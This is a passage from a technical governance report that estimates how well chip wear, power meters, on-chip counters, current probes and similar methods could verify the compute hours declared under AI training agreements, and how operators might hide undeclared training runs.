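The example also assumes that the prover used all its chips for the hidden run. If it owned a million chips and used 100,000 of them, the average hours across the fleet would rise by only 0.4 percent. Because this rise is a tenth as large as before, the verifier would have to measure a hundred times as many chips, about 100,000 instead of 1,000, to keep the random error as small relative to the hidden run.

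Sampling works better when one chip can prove a violation. In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a copy of the model weights about once every ten days, and one incriminating copy is enough. Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations by a prover who owns 100,000 chips. For a prover who owns 10 million, the number rises proportionally to about 6,000. A wear reading from one chip can't prove a violation, because an honest prover's chip could easily have the same reading.

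*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites an estimate that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that the number doubles roughly every nine months. If the hidden run were spread over all of these chips, it would take about three and a half hours on each. A verifier would therefore have to look for unusual wear in particular buildings or racks where other evidence had already raised suspicion.

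### Nearly new chips

Developers often train on their newest chips, whose wear changes fastest. Suppose the prover declares 1,000 hours per chip since the chips were new, but the hidden run has brought the true figure to 1,694. With the same constants, the chips would have slowed by 1.25 percent instead of 1.13 percent. The difference, about 0.12 percent of the frequency, is nearly eight times as large as in the two-year-old chips.

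Hiding the extra hours completely would also take a much larger error. The verifier would have to assume a temperature about 10 °C too high or a voltage about 24 millivolts too high.

Factory burn-in reduces this advantage. If the manufacturer took its first reading after a burn-in equivalent to 2,000 hours of normal use, the hidden run would slow the chips by a further 0.06 percent, about half as much as it would slow unworn ones. That slowdown is still far easier to detect than the change in old chips, as long as the verifier knows about the burn-in.

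### Readings before and after a declared period

A verifier who visits more than once could measure the wear added between visits. Suppose the chips have run for 17,520 hours by the first visit, and the second visit is 90 days later. The prover says the chips were off for 29 of those days and ran for 1,466 hours, but they actually ran for all 2,160 hours.

The hidden run now makes the true hours 47 percent higher than the declared ones, instead of 4 percent. If S₁ and S₂ are the shifts at the two visits and t₁ is the running time before the first, the hours in between are

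t₂ − t₁ = t₁ × [(S₂/S₁)^(1/n) − 1]

The constant for temperature and voltage cancels if conditions have stayed the same. A mistake in the earlier hours also matters less. If the verifier's figure for t₁ is 10 percent too high, the estimate for the 90 days is also 10 percent too high, which is small next to 47 percent.

The physical change is still tiny. Between the visits, the chips slow by 0.047 percent of their original frequency, when they should have slowed by 0.032 percent. The difference, 0.015 percent, is about the same as in the first example, so the two readings must be taken in almost exactly the same way. If the oscillators run 0.015 percent faster at the second visit because the test equipment has drifted or the test voltage is slightly higher, the evidence of the hidden run disappears.

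Recovery creates a similar problem. In an earlier example, a chip lost 2 percent of its shift with each tenfold increase in the time since shutdown. At that rate, if the second inspector waited a little over twice as long after shutdown as the first, recovery would cancel the difference. If the first inspector waited one hour, the second would also have to wait very nearly one hour to avoid this error.

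The prover could also hide the extra hours by running the chips about 7 °C cooler than before between visits, which would slow their wear. A change that large should be visible in temperature records, if the verifier has records it can trust.

The three cases compare as follows.

| Case | Declared hours | True hours | Extra slowdown, as a share of frequency | Temperature error or change that hides the run |
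|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old chips | 16,826 | 17,520 | 0.016 percent | 0.8 °C |
| Nearly new chips | 1,000 | 1,694 | 0.12 percent | 10 °C |
| 90 days between readings, old chips | 1,466 | 2,160 | 0.015 percent | 7 °C |

If the prover announces the shutdown in advance, the verifier could take readings at its start and end, and recovery would then help reveal a hidden run. Suppose the first reading comes one hour after the power goes off. A chip that stays off for the next 29 days would lose about 6 percent of its shift and speed up by about 0.11 percent. A chip that secretly ran until an hour before the second reading would slow by about 0.016 percent. The gap of 0.13 percent is eight times the slowdown from the run itself. However, a prover might imitate the missing recovery by briefly heating the chips. A verifier who was on site for both readings could probably check the shutdown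 more easily by sealing the racks or metering their power.

### Newer chips and larger runs

Frontier training runs now use newer chips than the H100 and more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The run lasted 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). For 100,000 chips, that is 216 to 288 million chip-hours.

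A run that long would be easier to find. It would make up 12 to 16 percent of two years of continuous operation and change the accumulated shift by about 3 to 4 percent. If the total slowdown is 2 percent, that change equals 0.05 to 0.07 percent of the frequency, several times the resolution of a good monitor. But assuming a temperature about 3 °C too high would still hide the run.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training GPT-6 Astra. Dividing this by the chip-hours gives an effective rate of roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, almost three times the rate in the H100 example. At that rate, the same 10²⁶ operations would need only about 25 million chip-hours on Blackwell GPUs.

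The run is shorter still on Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia's listed training rates for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs work out at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. The Rubin rows in the next table assume that the chips reach 40 percent of these peak rates.

| Chip | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Share of two years |
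|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | 29 days | 4.0 percent |
| Blackwell, at the GPT-6 Astra rate | 25 million | 11 days | 1.4 percent |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 million | 7 days | 1.0 percent |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 million | 40 hours | 0.2 percent |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2 million | 20 hours | 0.1 percent |

On two-year-old Rubin GPUs, an 8-bit run would change the frequency by less than 0.001 percent, about a tenth of the smallest change the best monitors can resolve. A fixed threshold becomes harder to verify from wear with every generation of chips. The problem would be less severe if the rule applied only to runs near the frontier, because those runs are growing too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

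Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or one every 31 hours. Inspectors measuring two years of chip wear at such a site could not detect a single day of undeclared work.

Some proposed rules have much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could do 10²³ operations in about 42 minutes, and even 1,000 H100s would need less than three days. Estimates based on wear therefore could not be used to check compliance with limits this low for any large fleet.

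### What the hours leave unknown about operations

Even if the verifier knew the powered hours exactly, several other uncertainties in the accounts would be larger than the hidden run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 100,000 H100s could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in two years, and the hidden run is again 4 percent of that total.

Idle time is the most direct problem. If the prover says that its chips were powered but idle for 5 percent of the two years, those hours could have produced 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The earlier example favored the verifier because the prover claimed that the chips were off. If the prover had called them idle, the expected wear might differ from wear during training only because idle chips run cooler or at a lower voltage. If the idle temperature were 40 °C instead of 60 °C and the voltage stayed the same, 694 idle hours would cause as much wear as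 about 230 busy ones. The hidden run would then raise the apparent hours by 2.7 percent instead of 4 percent, and a temperature error of half a degree would conceal it.

Misjudging utilisation causes an error of similar size. Suppose the verifier allows the prover enough chip-hours to complete its declared jobs at 40 percent of peak, but the prover's engineers reach 41.7 percent. The time saved would be enough for the hidden run. At 44 percent, they could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations.

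Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the achievable utilisation from similar jobs on similar hardware, or from a detailed model of the computation, but they expect significant error to remain. They also suggest that the verifier help honest provers reach the assumed rate, so that fewer of them have hours they can't explain. This would suit training better than answering users' queries, where a company may have good reason to accept lower utilisation to give faster replies.

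Recomputation adds to a chip's work but not to the declared total. During training, a chip runs data forward through the network, then works backward to calculate how to change the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which developers often recalculate instead of storing. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass increases the work by about a third.

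A prover could claim to have recomputed all its results when it had stored them. The declared jobs would then have taken only three-quarters of the time allowed, leaving a quarter of it free, enough for about 6 × 10²⁶ operations on the H100 fleet. The verifier could forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient.

Number format has the largest effect. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If the prover declared 16-bit training but used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, it would finish in half the time and could use the other half for about 2.5 × 10²⁷ undeclared operations. Rubin GPUs can train almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin's 4-bit training rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's,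 which implies a 4-bit peak of about 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for Blackwell. The rate calculated for GPT-6 Astra would be 11 percent of that peak, but about 44 percent of Blackwell's 16-bit peak. Chip-hours and operations alone therefore don't show which format OpenAI used.

Weighting operations by the number of bits in their numbers would narrow the gap. The draft treaty uses a measure of this kind for chip capacity, multiplying the rate of operations by the number of bits. By that measure, a Rubin GPU's peak is the same for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and about 2.2 times as high as for 16-bit ones. Existing legal thresholds count unweighted operations, so a verifier who applied the measure to a training run would still have to convert the result to unweighted operations.

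The verifier can check some of these claims by rerunning parts of the declared jobs on trusted hardware, which would show the number format and how much recomputation the code performs. The prover might respond by padding its declarations. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as declaring nearly identical jobs twice or submitting code with calculations that the prover never ran. They regard the calculations that never ran as the hardest of these to detect.

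Suppose that, after such checks, the verifier knew the utilisation to within 10 percent and the share of idle time to within 5 percentage points. If the two errors were independent, the combined error would be about 11 percent, or 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is nearly three times the size of the hidden run, before adding any error in the wear estimate.

### False alarms and missed runs

Suppose the verifier raises an alarm when the estimated hours exceed the declared hours by more than a threshold, set so that an honest prover would trigger the alarm 5 percent of the time. This rate is only an example, and a real agreement might require a much lower one. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the threshold is 1.645 times the combined random and shared error.

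For the two-year-old H100s, a sample of 1,000 chips with no shared error would give a threshold of 2.6 percent, and the verifier would miss the hidden run 18 percent of the time. A typical temperature error of 1 °C would raise the threshold to about 9 percent, more than twice the size of the run, and the verifier would then miss the run 82 percent of the time.

The next table applies the same false-alarm rate to the other cases. The random error is 1.6 percent, except in the case with two readings 90 days apart, where it is about 3 percent. A shared error of 25 percent corresponds to a temperature error of nearly 5 °C. In the two-reading case, a drift of 0.008 percent in the measured frequency could also cause it. The long-run case assumes a 105-day run, the middle of the range for GPT-6 Astra, on chips with two years of use.

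| Hidden run | Missed with random error only | Missed with 5 percent shared error | Missed with 25 percent shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days, two-year-old chips | 18 percent | 82 percent | 93 percent |
| 29 days, nearly new chips | Under 0.1 percent | Under 0.1 percent | 32 percent |
| 29 days, two readings 90 days apart | Under 0.1 percent | Under 0.1 percent | 54 percent |
| 105 days, two-year-old chips | Under 0.1 percent | 11 percent | 85 percent |

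These rates are for powered hours only. If the 11 percent error in converting hours to operations also applied, the verifier would miss the first run about 91 percent of the time, even if the shared temperature error were only 1 °C.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, most alarms can be false when few provers conceal runs. Suppose verifiers inspect 100 fleets like the one in the first example, each owned by a different prover, and five of the provers are concealing a run. With a 1 °C temperature error, the verifiers would on average catch about one of the five and wrongly suspect about five of the 95 honest provers, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

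The verifier would therefore have to investigate an alarm further before imposing any penalty. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous findings, first by asking for clarification and then by inspecting the suspicious site more closely. In extreme cases, it could demand that the prover turn off some of its chips during the investigation. For wear, a useful inspection would look for independent records of temperature and voltage. Measuring all 100,000 chips instead of 1,000 would reduce the share of runs missed only from 82 to 81 percent.

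The verifier would need to keep the total error in the estimated hours to about 1.2 percent to reduce both the false-alarm rate and the missed-run rate to 5 percent for the two-year-old chips. It could do this with a sample of 10,000 chips if it knew their average temperature over the two years to within 0.2 °C and every other shared error were negligible.

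## Other ways to count chip-hours, and what wear evidence could add

A verifier who knows how many chips a prover owns, and since when, has an upper limit on their chip-hours, because no chip can run for more than 24 hours a day. If the prover accepts that limit and accounts for every hour, the verifier doesn't need to measure the total. Baker and colleagues mention this option for provers who say their chips ran almost continuously. Evidence of how long the chips ran matters when the prover wants to subtract hours, for example because chips were broken, in storage or switched off.

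Verification researchers have proposed several ways to check such claims, and wear would have to add something to them.

| Method | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Works on installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed certificates | Active hours or operations | The chip's security hardware and firmware | Only if they have the right features |
| One-time memory | Hours of use, in fixed steps | The circuit that decides when to write | No |
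| Vendor telemetry | Utilisation, clock cycles, power | The prover and the vendor's software | Yes |
| Electricity meters | Energy, and whether a server is on | The meter and its seals | Yes |
| Supply-current monitoring | Whether work resembles the declared work | The probe and its reference recordings | Yes |
| Timing and memory probes | Whether a GPU has spare capacity right now | That the right GPU is answering | Yes |
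| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The maker of the tap | Yes, between servers |
| Re-running declared work | Whether jobs give the declared results | The verifier's own test computers | Yes |
| Wear | Stress accumulated since manufacture | The first reading, and the temperature and voltage history | Only with the manufacturer's help |

### Counters inside the chip

O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would issue signed certificates recording how many hours they had been active or how much computing they had done. Each chip would hold a private key, and the verifier would receive the matching public key in advance. A valid signature shows which chip produced a count, but a prover who tampers with the meter could still get a valid signature on a false count.

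The prover could also delete certificates it didn't want the verifier to see. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a running count of its certificates, for example by burning fuses, which are tiny links that a current breaks permanently. Zhang and Tehranipoor's usage counters for recycled chips also relied on permanent memory. If a chip burned one fuse for every 100 hours of use, 1,000 fuses would last more than 11 years, and the count would never be off by more than 100 hours. The hidden run in the previous section took 694 hours on each chip, so this counter would reveal it. But the counter would miss any hours when the prover had disabled the circuit that burns the fuses.

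Such counters would take up little space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to earlier work that Ansari cites, no functional prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms exist.

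Current GPUs have performance counters for debugging. On an H100, these can report operations, memory accesses and power use. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 keeps no sealed log. Cloud companies also record chip-hours to bill customers, and Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring today. But a prover that owns its data centre has no outside company to keep such records.

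### The used hard drives with two usage records

A second record can expose a false counter. In January 2025, the German technology site Heise began reporting that shops had sold used Seagate hard drives as new. Someone had reset the drives' standard usage log, SMART, so the drives appeared almost unused. Seagate drives also keep a less familiar log, FARM, which had not been reset. FARM had recorded 15,000 to 50,000 hours of use on many of the drives. Many apparently came from operations in China that mined the cryptocurrency Chia.

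Buyers could easily compare the two logs because both counted hours. They needed only free software and didn't have to know how hot the drive had been. But the second log was also just data, so a seller who knew about it and had the right tools might have been able to reset it too.

Wear could serve the same purpose for a GPU, and resetting the wear would require heating the chip. If a GPU's counter showed 100 hours after 15,000 hours of use, its BTI shift would be 2.7 times the shift expected from the counter reading, assuming a time exponent of n = 0.2. Changing the counter to 12,000 hours would be harder to detect, because the shift would be only 4.6 percent larger than expected, and a temperature error of about 4 °C could explain the difference.

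### Meters and current probes

Baker and colleagues propose counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. Seals and cameras would help detect tampering, and inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. These meters suit chips that are already installed because they don't depend on any function of the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power consumption with what its declared chips should draw, which could reveal undeclared chips.

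Energy is a much weaker guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. They call it β, and express it as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Two limits apply, and β is the smaller of them:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE/(r_hidden × C)

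capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

The declared work uses a share h of the machine's total capacity, C. It uses between r_low and r_high joules per operation, and the hidden work uses at least r_hidden joules per operation. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used for anything other than computing, such as running fans. γ is the ratio between the peak speeds of the hidden and declared work's number formats.

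For example, suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and takes between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules per operation, while hidden 8-bit work takes 0.5. Ignoring ΔE, the energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.4. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the capacity limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The energy limit is lower, so the prover could hide work equal to 40 percent of the machine's capacity by running the declared job at 1.0 picojoules per operation and using the saved energy for the hidden work.

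In measurements on A100s, the worst-case β was 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's declared capacity. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity while using the same energy as honest work. β fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and other restrictions applied.

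In a large fleet, even 0.059 of the total is a lot of computing. At their peak 16-bit rate, 100,000 H100s could do about 6.2 × 10²⁷ operations in two years. If the A100 result also held for H100s, an operator could hide up to 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations from the meter and the re-runs, nearly four times California's threshold. Wear evidence has a similar problem, but a meter at least shows when the energy was used, so the verifier can examine a suspicious week separately.

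Power use over time can also reveal training. During a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers simulated a power meter at the entrance to a data centre. Using five-minute recordings, their detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. All the power traces were simulated, and other jobs with a regular cycle could also trigger the detector.

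Probes on individual GPUs have produced stronger evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 in five-second samples, 930 from ordinary workloads and 680 from deliberately disguised ones. Their classifier separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for model families it had not seen. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent for one disguised form of light fine-tuning, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

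*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector built only from recordings of declared work, rather than examples of forbidden training. It flags anything that differs from the declared work, which suits compute accounting. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

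The detector can fail if its reference recordings include training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and the detector gave no sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made and later test the detector with known training. The experiment used one GPU and one small model, and nobody has shown that the method works across a large training cluster. It also covered only a few days, so it provides little evidence on whether ageing would change a chip's signature over years.

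### Probes, taps and re-running

A verifier could also test whether a GPU is free by giving it a puzzle. Monfared and colleagues designed puzzles that need most of a GPU's processors or memory, so a GPU that is also running a hidden job takes longer to solve them. On an Nvidia T4, the puzzles took longer when a language model was running at the same time, and a larger model caused a longer delay.

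Another of their tests fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, the verifier asks for a result that depends on this data. If the prover has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, fetching it takes longer.

These probes could support a claim that a chip was idle, but the verifier would have to keep sending them. Running the puzzles continuously uses power and causes wear, while running them only occasionally leaves periods unchecked. The prover might also let another GPU of the same model answer, since the proposed hardware fingerprint identifies the model rather than the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues present the probes as indicators of use, not proof.

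Network taps record the data that chips exchange, and large training runs require chips to exchange a lot of it. Baker and colleagues think tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult, but tapping those between servers would be more feasible. Even there, a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to store only samples. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from these samples that the chips ran only the declared program.

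Re-running part of a declared job checks how much of the total computing the declarations explain. The verifier starts from a saved stage of training, repeats a short stretch and compares the result with the next saved stage. A prover might try to fake this record, for instance by using code that loads finished weights instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues suggest checks against such tricks, including making the prover use a random order of training data, but researchers have done only limited experiments with these checks. A reliable count of chip-hours would also help, because it limits how much computing the prover could have used to produce a convincing fake.

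### What governance proposals say about wear

None of these methods requires measuring wear. Baker and colleagues do mention wear as one of many things that might change how many operations a chip does per joule. A verifier would use wear there to correct a power reading, not to estimate how long the chip had run.

Three other sources list ways to monitor or verify chip use, and none includes a test of wear. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including inspectors, cameras, on-chip and off-chip monitoring, re-running, chip registries and many other measures. Ansari discusses billing records, workload classification, customer identity checks, power monitoring and on-chip metering. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty, lists six methods, from cameras to re-running declared jobs.

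The list in *Article VII* is open-ended, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lets a technical body choose and update the methods, so inspectors could adopt a wear test without a new treaty. They would first need to find a claim for which a wear test would be a better check than a seal or a meter.

### Cross-checking a meter

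A prover could run a hidden cable around an electricity meter so that the meter records only half of the hours a group of chips ran. The chips would still wear during the unrecorded hours, so their BTI shift would be 15 percent larger than the meter's hours imply, assuming n = 0.2.

To catch this with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing it, the verifier would need to estimate the hours with a typical error of no more than about 21 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for other amounts of missing time, using the same constants as the previous section and chips that run at 60 °C and 0.90 V. The temperature and voltage columns each assume no other errors.

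| Hours missing from the meter | Largest typical error in estimated hours | Equivalent temperature error | Equivalent voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7 percent | 1.3 °C | 3 millivolts |
| 50 percent | 21 percent | 4 °C | 9 millivolts |
| 75 percent | 42 percent | 8 °C | 19 millivolts |
| 90 percent | 70 percent | 13 °C | 31 millivolts |

Wear might therefore reveal that a meter has missed most of a chip's use, but it is a poor way to detect small errors. The verifier would also need a trustworthy voltage history, which may be harder to get than a temperature history because the chip sets its own voltage.

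The verifier might use the meter's power readings to estimate the chips' temperature. If the prover had altered the meter to always read low, the chips would seem cooler than they were, and the wear estimate would be too high. That would widen the disagreement between the two records and make the fraud easier to notice. A cable that bypassed the meter only at certain hours would not have this effect.

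### Chips declared unused

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires parties to power off AI chips whose use nobody can verify. Inspectors or other approved mechanisms would continually check that the chips stay off. Wear evidence suits this case better than any other, because a chip that stays off should have no new wear. The declared number of hours is zero, so the verifier doesn't need to know how temperature or voltage affects the rate of wear.

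If two years of continuous use would slow unworn chips by 2 percent, a secret 29-day run would slow them by about 1 percent. After a factory burn-in equivalent to 2,000 hours of normal use, the same run would slow these chips by only 0.08 percent. That is still at least four times the smallest change the best monitors can resolve, which is 0.01 to 0.02 percent.

Wear measurements could miss shorter training runs. After that burn-in, the chips would slow by 0.02 percent over about 160 hours of use. In that time, 100,000 H100s could do 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the rate assumed earlier, which is below California's threshold but more than twice the EU's.

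As in the calibration experiment, the verifier could keep a few dozen chips from the same production lots in its own sealed store to reveal drift in the test equipment. It could also run some of them for a known time to check that the test detects use. Kimpson's current monitor needed a similar check, because a monitor that never raises an alarm may not be working.

Chips that were already old when they went into storage are harder to check. If the prover ran them for 29 days just before the second reading, as in the previous section's example, the run would show up as missing recovery, with a gap of about 0.13 percent between these chips and chips left idle. But if the prover ran them at the start of a 90-day storage period and then let them rest, the gap would shrink to about 0.02 percent. Unannounced readings would make this riskier for the prover.

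In most storage rooms, a numbered seal on each crate would be cheaper and more precise than measuring wear. Wear measurements would be most useful if a seal broke, records went missing, or the chips were in storage before any inspector arrived.

### History before monitoring began

Meters, taps and probes can't measure how chips were used before the instruments were installed. But an agreement might require each party to declare how it used its chips before joining, perhaps to establish whether it had already trained a model the others didn't know about. Besides wear on the chips, the party's own logs might be the only evidence of that earlier use.

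Suppose a prover declares that its two-year-old chips have run for 5,000 hours, when they have run for 17,520. Their BTI shift would be about 28 percent larger than the declaration implies. Heat alone could explain the difference only if the chips had averaged 86 °C instead of 60 °C, which their cooling records might rule out. But a supply voltage of 0.96 V instead of 0.90 V would also explain it, as would an error of 0.44 percentage points in the figure for the chips' original speed. A verifier could therefore use wear to challenge a grossly false history, but only with good records of the chips' supply voltage and original speed.

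Inspectors may also find chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared GPUs in a warehouse, they would want to know whether someone had been training models with them or had never switched them on. A chip with 15,000 hours of use has about twice the BTI shift of one with 500, so even a rough measurement could help distinguish heavy use from little use.

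Wear evidence would not establish what the chips had been used for. If the 10,000 GPUs were H100s with about 10,000 hours of use each, they could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the rate used earlier. If the estimate of hours were off by up to a factor of two, the total could be anywhere from 0.7 × 10²⁶ to 2.9 × 10²⁶. The owner could have used all of those operations to answer queries rather than to train a model.

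### Reading a reactor's history from graphite

Nuclear researchers have a much better method for reconstructing undocumented production. Many older reactors contain blocks of graphite, which slow neutrons so that they cause more fission. The neutrons turn some of the reactor's uranium into plutonium and also change trace impurities in the graphite. In the 1990s, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed a way to estimate a reactor's total plutonium output from these impurities. Inspectors drill small samples from the graphite and measure the ratios of isotopes, which are versions of an element with different masses.

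Boron shows how this works. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio of the two falls as the reactor runs:

R = R₀ × exp(−σΦ)

R₀ is the original ratio and R is the ratio today. Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ, the cross-section, measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. Solving for Φ gives Φ = ln(R₀/R)/σ. When about 63 percent of the boron-10 has gone, σΦ equals 1, and a 1 percent error in the ratio causes a 1 percent error in Φ. By comparison, for wear at n = 0.2, a 1 percent error in the shift causes a 5 percent error in the hours. If a reactor has run long enough to use up its boron-10, inspectors can use an element that changes more slowly, such as titanium.

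Researchers have tried the method on a retired reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales, and they generally put the error in its estimates of a reactor's total plutonium output at a few percent.

Calibration is easier for graphite than for chips because most of the constants are natural. Boron has nearly the same isotope ratio everywhere, so inspectors know the starting point without a factory record and can confirm it on unused graphite. Cross-sections are the same in every reactor, whereas the constants for transistor wear depend on a foundry's secret process. Heat has little effect on the isotopes and can't restore the original ratio. The neutrons that change the boron also produce the plutonium, so the measurement is closely tied to the quantity inspectors want to know, while a transistor's wear isn't tied in this way to the number of operations it has helped to perform.

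The method still needs the reactor's design and a model of how neutrons spread through it, because a few samples must represent the whole core. An owner could also replace some of the graphite, much as a prover could swap chips.

### Confidentiality and cost

A wear reading can reveal less about a chip's owner than most of the alternatives. A network tap may capture a company's data, and re-running a job requires its code and model weights, so Baker and colleagues would do the analysis on computers that both sides have secured. The frequency of a separate ring oscillator contains none of this information, but it does give some idea of how heavily the owner uses its chips, which a company or an army may want to keep private. The test equipment could report only whether the result agreed with the declaration, following O'Gara and colleagues' principle of disclosing only narrowly specified data.

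The temperature and voltage logs needed to interpret the reading are more sensitive, because they could show when the owner was training and when it was serving customers. The verifier might need only a summary, such as the total time the chip spent at each combination of temperature and voltage, without their order.

Taking the readings should be cheap. If an inspector tested 1,000 GPUs in servers of eight, and each server was out of service for three hours, the lost time would cost about $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Staff, travel and test equipment would probably cost more. Finding out beforehand how each model of GPU wears would be the larger expense. The calibration experiment outlined earlier would use about $1.6 million of GPU time. For comparison, Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of secure hardware for AI chips. Each new model would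 need at least some of this calibration again.

### Cooperation from the manufacturer

Relying on the chip's maker for factory records and test access could cause diplomatic as well as technical problems. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese inspectors checking American data centres might not accept its records without further evidence. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which the prover, the chip designer and the manufacturer work together against the verifier.

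For new chips, inspectors could watch the factory tests or repeat them on a random sample before delivery. For older chips, they could compare the maker's records with unused chips bought independently. Baker and colleagues also propose removing the layers of some chips one by one and scanning them, to check that the hardware matches its design. If inspectors were already destroying chips this way, a failure-analysis laboratory might also be able to measure the threshold voltages of individual transistors. These measurements would bypass the chip's firmware, but they would still need to be compared with measurements of unworn transistors.

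### How long new odometers would take

Nobody appears to have published a schedule for putting tamper-resistant odometers into AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to be in enough of the world's chips. On that schedule, odometers would become widespread in about 2032 to 2034 if work began now. The design might take less time, because a ring oscillator is much simpler than a secure operations meter. The slow calibration at normal voltage could continue after the first chips had shipped.

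Rapid growth would shorten the second stage. If the number of AI chips kept doubling every nine months and every new one had an odometer, three-quarters of all chips would have one after 18 months. If accelerators last about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, many of the older chips would go out of use soon afterwards. But today's 20 million chips would be more than enough for a large hidden run in the meantime, and a prover that wanted to avoid odometers could keep using its old chips for longer.

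Manufacturers could start keeping signed factory readings now, without changing their designs. They can't take these readings after a chip has entered service.
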